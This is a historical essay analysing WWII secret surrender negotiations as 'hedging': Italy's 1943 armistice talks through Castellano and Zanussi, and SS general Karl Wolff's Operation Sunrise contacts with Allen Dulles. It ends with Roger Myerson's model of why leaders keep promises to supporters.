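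They also agreed that Castellano would receive a portable radio and a code, so that Rome could reach Eisenhower's headquarters without sending anyone abroad. If the Italians could not accept by radio, they were to signal acceptance by giving Osborne a complaint that the Allies were slow to supply the complete list of Italian prisoners captured in Sicily. Any government at war might send such a complaint, so an enemy who read it would have learned nothing. Acceptance was due by 28 August, and the Allies would treat silence up to the 30th as a refusal. If Rome accepted, Castellano would fly to Sicily on the 31st, leaving at seven in the morning and following a fixed course.

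The hardest disagreement was over timing. The Allies wanted to announce the armistice five or six hours before their main landing, but Castellano asked for two weeks' notice. His government needed time to prepare for the German reaction, but telling the Italians the date that early might have lost the Allies the advantage of surprise. Smith promised only to pass on the request.

### A second envoy and a British general

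By the time Castellano got home, his colleagues had sent someone to look for him. General Giacomo Carboni, who commanded the mobile troops guarding Rome and had just become head of military intelligence, hated Castellano and wanted a more reliable man to keep an eye on him. After more than a week without news, others began to fear the Germans had caught Castellano. On 24 August General Giacomo Zanussi, from the army staff, left for Lisbon with instructions to replace Castellano if he had disappeared and otherwise to support him.

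Zanussi had no written orders either. Carboni suggested sending a British prisoner of war with him to show that he was genuine. They chose Lieutenant General Sir Adrian Carton de Wiart, who had lost an eye and an arm in his country's service and whom any British officer would recognise. Carton de Wiart also gave Zanussi a cover story. If the Germans stopped the two men, Zanussi could say he was arranging a prisoner exchange.

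Carton de Wiart could prove that people with access to important prisoners had sent Zanussi, but not which of those people he spoke for. Zanussi worked for General Mario Roatta, the army chief of staff, whom the Allies thought pro-German. Castellano had told them at Lisbon that Roatta did not know the secret. Eisenhower's staff now had to consider whether the two envoys represented rival factions, one of them close to the Germans.

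The British made matters worse by handing Zanussi the "long terms", the full political and economic conditions, which opened with the words "unconditional surrender" that Castellano had so far avoided. Smith feared that Zanussi would cable them to Rome and wreck the negotiation, so he had him flown to Algiers under the name Pierre Henri Lamartine, without his copy of the document. There Zanussi gave information about German forces that agreed with other sources, and convinced his questioners that he was genuine. He eventually wrote to Ambrosio recommending acceptance. Sending a second envoy is a sensible precaution against losing the first, but Zanussi caused the Allies several anxious days less than two weeks before their invasion.

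### What the secrecy cost in Rome

Badoglio kept the circle of people who knew as small as he could, and those inside it kept secrets from one another.

| Who | What he did not know |
|---|---|
| Roatta, army chief of staff | Castellano's mission, until 16 August |
| Guariglia, foreign minister | Zanussi's mission, when it left Rome |
| Badoglio and Ambrosio | That Castellano had reached the Allies, which Guariglia learned from a cable of 22 August |
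| Castellano | Zanussi's mission, until 27 August, and the long terms, until 3 September |
| Badoglio | The long terms, when he accepted the armistice |
| General Arisio, army commander in southern Italy | The armistice, until the radio announced it |

Guariglia expected Castellano back soon, so he did not pass on the cable. He did not know that Zanussi was about to leave, because the generals had avoided asking his ministry for a passport in case he objected. If either side had told the other, Zanussi would probably have stayed at home.

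The case of Roatta, the head of the army, shows why secrecy of this kind is tempting and what harm it can do. On 15 August he met the Germans at Bologna to discuss the defence of Italy, while Castellano was in Madrid offering to fight them. Roatta had never heard of this plan, so he argued in earnest about command and troop movements and could not give it away. When General Alfred Jodl of the German high command asked whether an Italian army returning from France was meant to face southern Italy or the Brenner Pass, on the road to Germany, Roatta refused to answer such a loaded question. But he had also spent the summer asking Germany for more troops, since he honestly believed that Italy could not hold off an Allied invasion without them. He was inviting in the same German forces that his government was asking the Allies to rescue it from.

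After Roatta learned the truth, Ambrosio suggested sending the top commanders written instructions for an armistice. Badoglio refused. "We must not give Germany the least possibility of discovering our intentions," he said. On 3 September he told the heads of the three services that the king had decided to negotiate and that they should place their forces accordingly, but again refused to put the order in writing.

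Roatta did more than anyone to prepare. As *The Italian Decision* recounts, he sent the army commanders Memoria 44, an outline order to attack German units and sabotage their communications if the Germans turned hostile or he gave the order. Officers delivered it between 2 and 5 September. Each commander had to sign the last page as a receipt and burn the rest in front of the courier. Arisio, who commanded in the south, where the Allies were about to land, never received a copy.

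### Acceptance, signature and second thoughts

Castellano's report from Lisbon produced three days of argument in Rome. Guariglia complained that nobody had authorised Castellano to offer military help. Ambrosio asked how to reply without refusing the armistice or accepting its conditions, and Castellano told him that the Allies wanted a yes or a no.

On 31 August Castellano flew to Cassibile in Sicily with a counter-proposal that Italy would announce the armistice only after at least fifteen Allied divisions had landed, most of them north of Rome. Smith answered that if the Allies could land fifteen divisions they would not be offering an armistice. He warned that a refusal would bring much harsher terms, and that the Allies would drive the Germans out of Italy whatever the Italians suffered.

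He was hiding how worried his own side was. The Allies planned to land three to five divisions at Salerno, well south of Rome, and to have no more than eight there after two weeks. General Harold Alexander, who would command the invasion, estimated that the Germans had nineteen divisions in Italy and feared a disaster if the sixteen Italian divisions helped them. The British despatch in The Gazette says that "the bluff was not called". A hedger usually knows little about how badly the challenger needs him. The Italians thought they were pleading with an overwhelming force, and might have held out for more if they had known the truth. They did obtain one concession, an American airborne division that would land near Rome to help defend the city.

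The king consented on 1 September, and Ambrosio radioed that the answer was affirmative. Castellano returned to Cassibile the next day thinking the matter was settled. When Smith found that Castellano had no authority to sign, the Allied officers walked out and left him in his tent for hours. According to *The Armistice*, Badoglio first wired that his earlier reply had contained "implicit acceptance", but the Allies insisted on explicit authority. It came at about five in the afternoon on 3 September, and Castellano signed a quarter of an hour later. The Allies' insistence looks justified, because five days later Carboni proposed that the king disown Castellano on the ground that no one had authorised his pledges.

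Smith then gave Castellano the long terms. Castellano objected that the promise of leniency was worded only generally, so Smith wrote to Badoglio that the additional clauses had "only a relative value insofar as Italy collaborates in the war against the Germans".

That same day in Rome, Badoglio received a new German ambassador, who proposed that Germany take control of active operations in Italy. Badoglio said he welcomed the idea.

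In mid-August Eisenhower's headquarters had fixed the landing for 9 September, but Castellano still did not know the date. On 4 September Smith told him, in a lowered voice, that it would come within two weeks. Castellano reasoned that Smith would not have mentioned two weeks if he meant less than one. He wrote home that the landing would come between the 10th and the 15th, "possibly the 12th", and Ambrosio treated this guess as fact.

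Two American officers, General Maxwell Taylor and Colonel William Gardiner, travelled to Rome on 7 September to check the arrangements for the airborne landing. They entered the city in a Red Cross ambulance, their uniforms splashed so they would look like airmen pulled from the sea. According to *The Renunciation*, Carboni told them that his troops had ammunition for only a few hours and that the Germans would take Rome if Italy announced an armistice. The Americans insisted on seeing Badoglio, who agreed with Carboni. At about one in the morning on 8 September, Badoglio wrote to Eisenhower that he could no longer accept an immediate armistice. Later that morning Taylor radioed "Situation innocuous", the code for cancelling the airborne operation.

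Eisenhower's reply reached Rome at about half past five that afternoon. He threatened to "publish to the world full record of this affair" if the Italians failed to cooperate as they had agreed. *The Surrender* describes the council that followed at the king's palace. Carboni wanted the king to disavow the negotiations and, if necessary, dismiss Badoglio. Major Luigi Marchesi, who had been present when Castellano signed, pointed out that if the Allies published the documents, Italy could not go back to Germany either. While the council argued, Eisenhower announced the armistice on the radio. The king decided it was too late to change sides again, and at 7.45 Badoglio confirmed the armistice on air.

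In August the government could still have claimed that General Castellano was expressing only his own views. By September the Allies had a signed armistice and a set of Badoglio's telegrams, which they could use to expose Badoglio to the Germans at any time.

Failures in the secret channel caused some of the Italians' surprise. The Allies had promised to signal the day of the announcement with a half-hour of Verdi on the BBC and a short talk about Nazi activities in Argentina. They cancelled the Verdi and told Rome, but Carboni, whose service ran the secret radio, apparently did not pass the message on. For some reason London never broadcast the talk on Argentina. The final warning by secret radio seems not to have gone out. Until Eisenhower's telegram arrived, the Italians waiting for these signals could therefore believe that they still had several days.

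### Achse

German planners had been preparing for an Italian collapse since May. By 1 August they had a complete plan, Operation Achse ("Axis"), for German units to take over Italy by force when they received the code word. Under the final version, of 30 August, the units were to disarm Italian soldiers, accept any who wished to fight for Germany, and let the rest go home.

Hitler was sure of Badoglio's treason within days of Mussolini's fall. On 29 July, before any Italian envoy had left Rome, the Germans intercepted a telephone call between Roosevelt and Churchill. The two said only that they expected an Italian approach, but Hitler took the call as confirmation. Field Marshal Albert Kesselring, the German commander in southern Italy, believed Badoglio's assurances, and Hitler let him keep reassuring the Italians while more German divisions crossed the Alps.

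The Italians could have tried to stop those divisions, but then they would no longer have looked like loyal allies. On 31 July General Alessandro Gloria turned back a German infantry division at the Brenner Pass. The next day Badoglio insisted on avoiding a battle, and Gloria had to let the division in by rail. Later in August the high command gave up the other Alpine passes in much the same way. The German troops admitted that summer later disarmed the Italians.

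The pretence deceived some Germans to the end. On 3 September, the day Castellano signed, the German naval attaché in Rome reported that people in high circles believed Badoglio wanted peace only with Germany's consent, because he took Italy's honour as an ally very seriously. The pretence also gained some time. Kesselring had argued for postponing a planned seizure of Rome until Germany had undeniable proof that Italy was negotiating, and the Germans still had none on 7 September.

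Kesselring issued the code word on the evening of 8 September. *The Dissolution* recounts that he had two divisions near Rome against more than five Italian ones, and controlled the city within two days. Some Italian units fought well. Others gave up after the Germans told them that the war was over and they could go home, a message that sounded much like Badoglio's own broadcast. The Italian forces in northern Italy and occupied France, half a million troops or more, collapsed, as did nearly all of the 600,000 troops in the Balkans, Greece and the Aegean. The Germans sent many of the disarmed soldiers to forced labour.

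### Double game or German preparation?

Germany would probably have occupied much of Italy whatever Badoglio did. It had planned the occupation before he took office, and Hitler was suspicious regardless of what the envoys did. Some Italian officers, including Zanussi, had wanted to break with Germany at once and trust the Allies to help. At the end of July, Italy would have faced fewer German troops, but the Allies were still fighting in Sicily and did not reach the mainland until 3 September, so Italy might have faced Germany alone for a month.

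German preparation does not explain why the seizure was so easy. The German high command had expected more trouble in the north. The Italian fleet's commanders had Allied instructions about where to sail. They told the Germans at La Spezia that the fleet was leaving to attack the invasion convoys, and most of it reached Allied ports, although German aircraft sank the battleship *Roma*. Ships could leave more easily than an infantry division in Greece. On land, General Gastone Gambarra knew of the plan Memoria 44 but waited for an order to use it, and on 9 September he telephoned from Fiume to ask whether it was in force.

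Nobody in command had done so. Soon after midnight Ambrosio had ordered the forces in the Balkans and the Aegean not to start hostilities with the Germans. Roatta's staff urged him to put Memoria 44 into effect, but he would not contradict Ambrosio, who wanted Badoglio's agreement and could not find him. By about five in the morning the king and Badoglio were leaving Rome by car. They eventually reached Brindisi, in the far south. Garland and Smyth note in *The Second Capitulation* that the two men still had Castellano's radio and code there, while the Germans controlled four-fifths of the country.

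Secrecy explains some of this, because it kept Arisio ignorant and prevented staffs from planning together before the announcement. But it cannot explain the night of 8 September, when the armistice was public and an order to resist would have given nothing away. Garland and Smyth blame a "paralysis of will at the top", and the events of that night support them. For five weeks Badoglio had avoided written orders and any move that the Germans could call hostile, which had helped to deny Hitler his proof. He continued to do so after the broadcast, when it could no longer protect him or his army.

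## What hedgers offer and what they are promised: German officers and the Allies

Eighteen months after German troops disarmed the Italian army, the German commanders in northern Italy were looking for a way to surrender. Officers in their position could offer the Allies information, the safety of prisoners, or the surrender of their troops. They could also offer not to destroy a power station or launch a raid. In return they wanted to stay alive and out of prison, and some hoped for a post in postwar Germany. But no court would enforce such a bargain, and the Allies had learned to be wary of Germans who proposed one.

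### Why the Allies distrusted German approaches

In the autumn of 1939 two British intelligence officers in the Netherlands, Captain Sigismund Payne Best and Major Richard Stevens, believed they were in touch with German generals who wanted to overthrow Hitler. The "Major Schämmel" who claimed to speak for the generals was Walter Schellenberg of the SD, the SS intelligence service. The British gave him a radio set. On 9 November Best and Stevens drove to a café on the border near Venlo, hoping to meet one of the generals, and an SD squad dragged them into Germany. Dirk Klop, a Dutch officer who had come with them, died of his wounds. Best and Stevens spent the rest of the war in captivity.

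Schellenberg was a provocation agent in Begoum's sense, and he did lasting damage to real conspirators he had never met. They told much the same story he had told, so British officials tended to suspect them too. In January 1941 Churchill told his foreign secretary to answer German peace feelers with absolute silence.

A genuine deal could also hurt the Allies. Admiral François Darlan, who commanded the armed forces of Vichy France, the government that collaborated with Germany, happened to be in Algiers when American and British troops landed there on 8 November 1942. He ordered the French forces to stop fighting, and in return Eisenhower recognised him as the head of French North Africa. The ceasefire spared Allied troops a longer fight, but the exchange was plain to everyone and caused an outcry in Britain and America, where many people asked why their armies were putting a collaborator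 in office. Roosevelt had to call the arrangement a temporary expedient. Darlan complained that the Americans meant to squeeze him like a lemon and then drop him. A young French monarchist shot him dead on Christmas Eve, before it was clear whether they would.

In January 1943, at the Casablanca conference, Roosevelt announced that the Allies would accept only unconditional surrender. This reassured the Soviet Union that its partners would not make a separate peace, and the public that there would be no more deals like the one with Admiral Darlan of Vichy France. The Allies soon bent the rule for Italy, but it meant that they would promise German officers nothing in advance.

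In *Report on the Sunrise*, Dulles and von Gaevernitz (1945) complained that Nazi propaganda had used the formula to strengthen the army's morale. Allen Dulles ran the Swiss office of the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the American wartime intelligence service, and Gero von Gaevernitz was his assistant. Nearly every German who wanted to talk to the Americans eventually tried to reach one of them.

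### Himmler's lawyer and the Canaris circle

Carl Langbehn did so in 1943. He was a Berlin lawyer who knew Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, because their daughters were school friends. That August, Langbehn arranged for Johannes Popitz, the Prussian finance minister and a secret opponent of Hitler, to suggest to Himmler that he might negotiate with the West. Langbehn talked to Himmler's chief of staff, Karl Wolff. Himmler did not agree to the idea, but he did not have anyone arrested. Langbehn then went to Switzerland with Himmler's knowledge to sound out the Allies.

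The Gestapo soon decoded an Allied message reporting that Himmler's lawyer had arrived with peace feelers. Once others in Berlin knew of it, Himmler had the lawyer, Langbehn, arrested. The People's Court sentenced Langbehn to death a year later. Himmler had been hedging through someone he could disown, so he could learn what the Allies might offer while Langbehn bore nearly all the risk of detection.

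The officers around Admiral Wilhelm Canaris, who headed the Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service, had different reasons for contacting the enemy. In the spring of 1940 Hans Oster, one of his closest subordinates, warned the Dutch military attaché in Berlin that Germany was about to attack in the west. Germany was winning at the time. An official who expects his own side to win has nothing to gain from the enemy's gratitude, so Oster's warnings are much better evidence of principle than anything a German general did in 1945. (They achieved little. Hitler had postponed the attack so often that few people still believed the dates.)

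Hans Bernd Gisevius, an Abwehr officer posted to the consulate in Zurich, began telling Dulles about the conspiracy against Hitler in early 1943. The British suspected that he was a plant. He won Dulles's trust partly by revealing that the Germans were reading a code used in Bern. The Americans could check this warning, and it deprived Germany of a source. Gisevius returned to Berlin for the attempt on Hitler's life in July 1944, hid for months after it failed, and escaped to Switzerland with forged papers from the OSS. The SS hanged Canaris and Oster in April 1945.

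Canaris is harder to classify than Oster or Gisevius, since he protected the conspirators while running an intelligence service that worked for Hitler's victory. The conspirators mostly asked for something on Germany's behalf, such as an assurance that the Allies would treat a government without Hitler better than one with him. Roosevelt and Churchill could not give that assurance without abandoning unconditional surrender, whereas the Allies could much more easily satisfy an officer who only wanted to save himself.

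### Wolff looks for a way out

Karl Wolff became head of the SS and police in Italy in September 1943, and from July 1944 he also held a senior army post behind the front. According to Abplanalp's *When Switzerland came to the aid of an SS General*, Wolff realised that autumn that Germany had lost the war and began to look for a way out. He had more to fear from defeat than most generals. In 1942 he had helped to find the trains that carried the Jews of Warsaw to the Treblinka death camp, and had thanked a railway official in writing for his help.

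The CIA's *Memoranda for the President*, a set of OSS reports to the White House, describe several other approaches to the Allies that winter. An embassy official claimed that Field Marshal Albert Kesselring, the German commander in Italy, would surrender and even fight Hitler if the Allies could "make it worth their while". Two senior officers on the Western Front, Siegfried Westphal and Johannes Blaskowitz, questioned the point of letting the Allies through if they would then be treated as war criminals. Dulles's office reported that they wanted personal assurances, and perhaps a role in keeping order afterwards. Wilhelm Harster, Wolff's subordinate, had tried to reach the Allies through Italian industrialists. They had turned him away because they suspected that Hitler was behind the approach.

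Wolff's approach succeeded partly because each person who carried it could vouch for the next. Baron Luigi Parrilli, an Italian businessman, had a nephew who had attended Max Husmann's boarding school in Switzerland. *The Capitulation*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, reports that Husmann posted a bond of 10,000 francs so that Parrilli could get a Swiss visa. Husmann knew Max Waibel of Swiss military intelligence, and Waibel knew Dulles. The Americans trusted their Swiss contact but not Parrilli, so they cabled Washington about a company he had represented in Europe for fifteen years. His former employers replied that "you can count on him if he gives his word".

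Waibel had his own reasons to help, since Switzerland did not want a wrecked economy on its southern border or a beaten German army crossing it.

### Two prisoners as proof

On 3 March Wolff's envoy, Eugen Dollmann, met one of Dulles's associates in Lugano. The associate was to listen and make no comment, but he also carried a paper naming two prisoners: Ferruccio Parri, a leader of the Italian resistance, who was in an SS prison in Verona, and Major Antonio Usmiani, who had built an intelligence network in northern Italy and was in a prison in Milan. If the Germans were serious, they were to release both men unconditionally in Switzerland.

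Five days later SS guards delivered the two men to the Swiss frontier. Both had thought they were being taken to a firing squad. Wolff said he was giving up his most important hostage.

The prisoners' release was a better test than the troop positions that General Castellano had given the Allies in Lisbon, most of which they already knew. Only someone with authority over prisons in two cities could have arranged it, and he had to give up something valuable. But Himmler could have ordered the same release to deceive the Americans, just as Soviet services sacrificed good information through their double agents. The release therefore showed that Wolff had power, but not whether he was sincere. Dulles and von Gaevernitz admitted that at that stage they were "more interested in his power than in his morals".

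The release was also easy to notice. Himmler asked Wolff about the missing prisoners later that month. In April a press report linked Parri's release to talks about the German army's future, and Mussolini, who still headed a puppet government in the north, demanded an explanation. An official who proves himself to the challenger with such a visible act also gives the incumbent evidence against him.

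### Zurich and Ascona

Dulles received Wolff at his apartment in Zurich on the evening of 8 March. Wolff had sent ahead a list of people who could vouch for him, with Hitler's former deputy Rudolf Hess first and the Pope second. They talked for about an hour. Wolff accepted that the German armies must surrender unconditionally and thought he could persuade Kesselring to join him.

The next day he told Gaevernitz what else he could do at once:

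- stop active operations against the Italian partisans and merely keep up appearances
- send several hundred Jews interned at Bolzano to Switzerland
- take responsibility for the safety of 350 British and American prisoners at Mantua
- look for another resistance leader whom Parri wanted freed
- help Italian officers held in Germany to come home.

Most of what he offered the Allies was inaction or the safety of people already in his power. An official gives up little by making such offers, and his superiors can't easily detect them, since an operation that never takes place leaves few traces. For the same reason, the challenger can't easily tell whether it got what it was promised.

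According to the CIA memorandum of 10 March, Wolff asked for nothing for himself, neither safety nor special treatment as a possible war criminal. This may not mean much, because he probably understood that an open request would end the conversation. Husmann had already told Dollmann that the Germans could not bargain over terms, and he had prepared Wolff for the meeting as they travelled to Zurich together.

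Wolff's main offer, the surrender, depended on other people. By the time he got home, Hitler had summoned Kesselring to Germany to command the Western Front. At a second meeting, in Ascona on 19 March, Wolff listed the forces he could commit alone. They included about 15,000 German SS and police and 65,000 other Germans, mostly supply troops, together with 100,000 Italians and a mixture of Cossacks, Serbs, Slovenes and Czechs on whom he could not rely. He expected the regular army to crush them from both sides.

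The two "military advisers" who questioned him that afternoon were Lyman Lemnitzer, an American general, and Terence Airey, a British one. They had entered Switzerland with the identity tags of two army sergeants. Airey bought a dachshund there, which the Americans considered an excellent security measure because nobody would expect a general on a secret mission to shop for a dog.

Wolff drove to the Western Front, where, by his account, Kesselring told him to go ahead but would not join in. Heinrich von Vietinghoff, Kesselring's successor in Italy, agreed that further fighting was pointless but did not want to be a traitor. Through Parrilli, he asked for his army to return home with military honours and for part of it to be kept together to maintain order in Germany. Later suggestions were that the troops stand at attention when the Allies arrived and keep their belts and bayonets when they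 went home.

Hedgers can want more than life, liberty and office. Vietinghoff wanted above all to be able to say that he had behaved decently. The Allies would have given up almost nothing by granting the request about belts and bayonets, but they refused because even a small concession would have turned an unconditional surrender into a negotiated one. They also refused to put anything in writing before German officers with full powers reached Allied headquarters, so Parrilli had to memorize their messages.

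### What Wolff told each side

The Americans pressed Wolff hard on whether Himmler knew about his contacts with them, because they feared another Venlo. Over the next seven weeks, Wolff described these contacts very differently to different people.

| When (1945) | Listener | Wolff's account |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | Gaevernitz | He was acting independently, and Himmler knew nothing |
| Late March | Himmler | He had released prisoners in exchange for a captured German officer, as a birthday present for Hitler, and was obeying Hitler's recent secret order to seek contact with the Allies |
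| Mid-April | Himmler, by letter | The war was lost, and Himmler should use Wolff's contact to surrender all of Germany |
| Mid-April | Hitler | The talks were a ploy to gain time and divide the Allies |
| 28 April | Vietinghoff and other colleagues | The Allies had refused the political conditions that one of them wanted (Wolff had never raised them) |

Wolff had prepared the story about the exchange in advance. At Ascona he and the Americans agreed that he would explain his trip as prisoner business, and he asked them for a German officer to make the story more convincing.

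Wolff's double game gave him a good defence. Himmler and Hitler both had some interest in contacts with the West, so he could present the same meetings to Berlin as obedience and to the Allies as treason. If the Western Allies had fallen out with the Soviet Union, he could have claimed credit in Berlin. He was still not safe. On 1 April Himmler telephoned him to say that he had moved Wolff's wife and children back to a place near Salzburg, where he could take better care of them.

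How far Wolff deceived each side is still uncertain. The Americans knew of his conversations with Himmler mainly from him and his messengers. According to *The Capitulation*, he told Dulles through intermediaries that he had convinced Hitler the talks were a trick. He could have reported the same thing if he really had been tricking the Americans on Hitler's behalf. His actions in the last week of the war are the best evidence that he wasn't.

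### Moscow objects

On 12 March the American ambassador in Moscow told Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, about the approach. Molotov had no objection as long as Soviet officers took part. Lemnitzer was still working out how to smuggle a Russian into Switzerland when he reached Bern on the 15th, but the next day the Western governments told Moscow that no Soviet representative would attend the talks. Molotov replied on 22 March that the Western governments were negotiating "behind the back of the Soviet Union".

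*Operation Sunrise Crossword*, an introduction to the leaders' letters, explains that the talks fed a Soviet suspicion that Washington wanted a separate peace. Stalin told Roosevelt that the president's own generals were withholding information from him. Roosevelt replied by accusing Stalin's informants of "vile misrepresentations".

Stalin was wrong if he thought the Western Allies had already made a deal, but he had understood what some of the Germans wanted. Parrilli's first message to Husmann had mentioned SS officers who hoped to join the British and Americans in keeping the Russians out of Europe. Germany could gain from the secret talks even if they led to no surrender, because holding them was enough to set its enemies against one another.

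On 20 April the British and American chiefs of staff ordered Dulles to break off contact. They no longer believed Vietinghoff meant to surrender on acceptable terms, and they cited complications with the Russians. Three days later Wolff arrived in Switzerland with his adjutant, Major Wenner, and Lieutenant Colonel Victor von Schweinitz, who carried Vietinghoff's written authority to sign.

### The surrender

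Dulles was under orders not to meet them, but the Swiss were not. Waibel put the Germans up at his house near Lucerne and told them of some difficulties on the Allied side. After about two days Wolff started for home, but he was only a few miles into Italy when partisans surrounded the villa where he had stopped. They would probably have shot him.

Gaevernitz decided to rescue Wolff, reasoning that he would be more useful at German headquarters than dead or held by the partisans. Donald Jones, an OSS man whom many of the partisans knew, drove to the villa by night, talked his way through their lines and brought Wolff out in civilian clothes. Whatever anyone had promised Wolff, the Americans had now saved his life before he had signed anything. Gaevernitz used the occasion to obtain new pledges from him in a Lugano hotel, including one to arrest Himmler if Himmler came to Italy.

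By then the chiefs of staff had lifted their ban. Schweinitz and Wenner flew to Allied headquarters at Caserta, near Naples. Wenner had orders to sign whatever the terms were. Schweinitz argued for most of a night against sending the prisoners to Britain or America, but won no concessions. Both men signed the surrender on 29 April, with a Soviet general among the observers, and Schweinitz warned as he signed that he was exceeding his powers. The surrender was to take effect at noon Greenwich time on 2 May.

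The plan nearly failed even then. Franz Hofer, the Nazi governor of the Tyrol, had joined it hoping to keep control of his province, and he told Kesselring about it when he lost that hope. Kesselring dismissed Vietinghoff on 30 April. Wolff and Vietinghoff's chief of staff, Hans Röttiger, locked up the new commander for most of the next day, but the two army commanders refused to obey men who had arrested their superior. Late that evening the two agreed to order the ceasefire themselves. An hour later German radio announced Hitler's death, which released them from their oath. At 1.15 in the morning an order came to arrest several of the officers involved, and Wolff surrounded his headquarters with tanks. Kesselring gave way at 4.30, after arguing by telephone for two hours.

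(Much of this comes from a statement that Wolff wrote a few days later, with an obvious interest in looking brave. Vietinghoff's notes confirm the outline and leave out the arrests.)

### What the early surrender saved

Churchill told Parliament that nearly a million men had surrendered. Fighting in Italy stopped six days before the general German surrender took effect. Dulles and von Gaevernitz thought the earlier end might have spared thousands of Allied lives and a great deal of Italian industry and art.

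The six days may overstate what the German officers had to offer. By late April the Allies had beaten the German army south of the River Po and forced much of it to leave its heavy weapons behind. On the 28th Vietinghoff noted that fighting would end within a day or two with or without an agreement. *The Capitulation* concludes that the Germans laid down their arms only after they had been defeated in the field and had nowhere left to go. Still, troops without an order to stop could have gone on fighting in Alpine valleys, and some younger officers at headquarters wanted to continue.

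Several people deserve or claim credit for preventing destruction. Wolff wrote that he had won over the naval commander, so that the ports of Genoa and Trieste mostly survived. Vietinghoff wrote that he himself had undertaken to protect the harbours and that Admiral Karl Dönitz had approved by telephone. At Genoa, the German commander had surrendered to the partisans a week before the ceasefire. Vietinghoff also said that he had prepared orders against unnecessary demolition before Wolff first told him about the talks on 1 April. Wolff's promises probably helped, but nobody can say how much.

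The surrender would have been worth far more in March, when it could have ended the war in Italy two months early. Early in April Dulles's office guessed that the Germans were waiting for chaos at home so that they could act "without serious risk to themselves and their families". Vietinghoff's notes largely support this guess. He would settle only when nobody could accuse him of stabbing the army in the back and Germany no longer had a government able to negotiate, but by then the Allies hardly needed him. Challengers that deal with hedgers generally face this problem, because as a war is lost, an army's surrender becomes less useful at least as fast as it becomes safer to offer.

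### Did anyone promise Wolff anything?

Three weeks after the ceasefire, Dulles and Gaevernitz wrote that "no promises were given as a price for that surrender" and declined to judge Wolff's record before March 1945.

In August 1947 Husmann gave a different account in a letter to Telford Taylor, the American chief prosecutor at Nuremberg. He wrote that he and Waibel, as Swiss, had assured Wolff that the British and Americans would honour their promise "even without any written contract". He described it as a promise of loyal treatment and possible cooperation in the new Germany, and argued that nobody could now break it merely because Wolff belonged to the SS. Abplanalp points out that Husmann never said exactly what the promise was. Husmann also had a reputation to protect, because Swiss magazines had celebrated him as a peacemaker and it would have been embarrassing if his partner had been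 convicted of war crimes.

The historian Kerstin von Lingen examined the question in *Allen Dulles, the OSS, and Nazi war criminals* (2013), using files that the CIA began to release in 1998 and the private papers of several participants. She concludes that Dulles quietly agreed to protect Wolff from prosecution in the months after the war. But she describes her case as circumstantial, because no document explicitly calls for his protection, and she thinks none ever existed.

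Von Lingen's evidence about what happened afterwards is much stronger. Dulles, Gaevernitz, Lemnitzer and Airey all worked on Wolff's behalf. At Nuremberg Wolff appeared only as a witness, even though investigators had material on his part in the murder of Jews and in medical experiments on prisoners. In 1948 the British military governor, Brian Robertson, blocked other countries' requests to extradite him and left him to a German denazification court. Von Lingen found that Robertson also had word passed to Wolff's lawyer that the British had enough evidence to incriminate Wolff but would not use it if he kept the surrender talks out of his defence. The court sentenced him for belonging to the SS, and he went free in 1949 because he had already spent long enough in custody.

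These accounts can be reconciled. Dulles may have made no explicit promise, while Husmann and Waibel may have told Wolff, perhaps sincerely, that he could rely on American gratitude. In that case, each man could later give an honest account, and Wolff would still have believed he had a deal. Go-betweens are useful to a challenger partly because it can benefit from assurances it never gave.

The protection Wolff received after the war does not prove that anyone promised it to him during the war. The British message of 1948 looks like a new bargain, in which Wolff offered silence in return for leniency. A trial might have shown that Western officers had held secret talks with an SS general despite the policy of unconditional surrender, and that Stalin had some reason to worry. The Allies would have wanted to avoid this whether or not anyone had promised Wolff protection.

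### What the protection cost

In 1964 a Munich court sentenced Wolff to fifteen years in prison for his part in the murder of 300,000 Jews at Treblinka. He left prison in 1969. Abplanalp gives ill health as the reason, and von Lingen mentions repeated American interventions. Wolff had lived freely for thirteen years before his arrest in 1962, and he lived freely for another fifteen after his release.

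According to the publisher's summary of von Lingen's book, the Western Allies in some cases kept evidence from the prosecution, which limits what a court can establish about everyone involved, not just Wolff. Members of Wolff's staff were also protected, and American intelligence employed some of them. Meanwhile, the Nuremberg prosecutors were arguing that the entire SS was a criminal organisation.

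Wolff can be roughly compared with Kesselring, who refused to commit himself until the last hours. In 1947 a British court sentenced Kesselring to death for war crimes, but the British commuted the sentence and released him in 1952 after a public campaign. Wolff's hedging probably saved him from a death sentence or a long imprisonment, but he first went free only three years before Kesselring. An officer deciding in 1945 could not have known that the Allies would lose interest in punishment so quickly.

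Von Lingen weighs these drawbacks against what she sees as a large strategic gain, above all an advantage at Trieste. She seems to overstate the gain. Around 10 April the German high command had moved the area east of the River Isonzo, including Trieste, out of Vietinghoff's command, so his surrender did not cover it, and Yugoslav partisans entered the city before the ceasefire. She argues more convincingly that the hope of such a gain made Western officials willing to deal.

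### Why a challenger might keep its word

Once Wolff's troops had surrendered, he could do nothing more for the Allies in Italy, but they could still have had a self-interested reason not to put him on trial. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, by the economist Roger Myerson (2008), explains how such a reason can arise. A leader needs supporters to win power, and they will take risks for him only if they expect a reward. Once he has won, he is tempted to keep everything, so he must have something to lose by cheating them.

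In Myerson's model, a ruler collects revenue $R$ a year and owes his supporters a total of $B$ a year. New rivals attack $\lambda$ times a year on average, and he defeats each with probability $w$ if his supporters fight. He discounts the future at the rate $\delta$. If he pays what he owes, his position is worth

$$\frac{R-B}{\delta+\lambda-\lambda w}.$$

If he cheats one supporter, and the rest hear of it and abandon him, he keeps all the revenue until the next rival removes him. That is worth $R/(\delta+\lambda)$. Comparing the two, he pays as long as

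$$\frac{B}{R} \le \frac{\lambda w}{\delta+\lambda}.$$

Suppose $\delta$ is 0.05 and $w$ is one half. A ruler who faces a new rival every five years can credibly promise up to 40 percent of his revenue. If a rival appears only every fifty years, he can credibly promise only about 14 percent, and a ruler who expects no more rivals has no reason to pay anybody. So supporters should trust a leader more when he will need help again soon.

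Supporters must also be able to tell each other how the leader treats them. If each deals with him alone and never hears how he treats the others, he loses only one man's help by cheating that man, so he can credibly promise less and recruit fewer people. Myerson argues that this is why a strong leader wants a court where his main supporters can meet and judge him together, since their power to bring him down makes his promises believable.

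The Western Allies expected a new rival in 1945. Von Lingen describes contingency plans to use German units against Yugoslav or Soviet forces, and the intelligence services wanted Germans who knew about communism. Intelligence officers had reason to want a reputation for looking after people who helped them, especially Dulles, who became head of the CIA in 1953.

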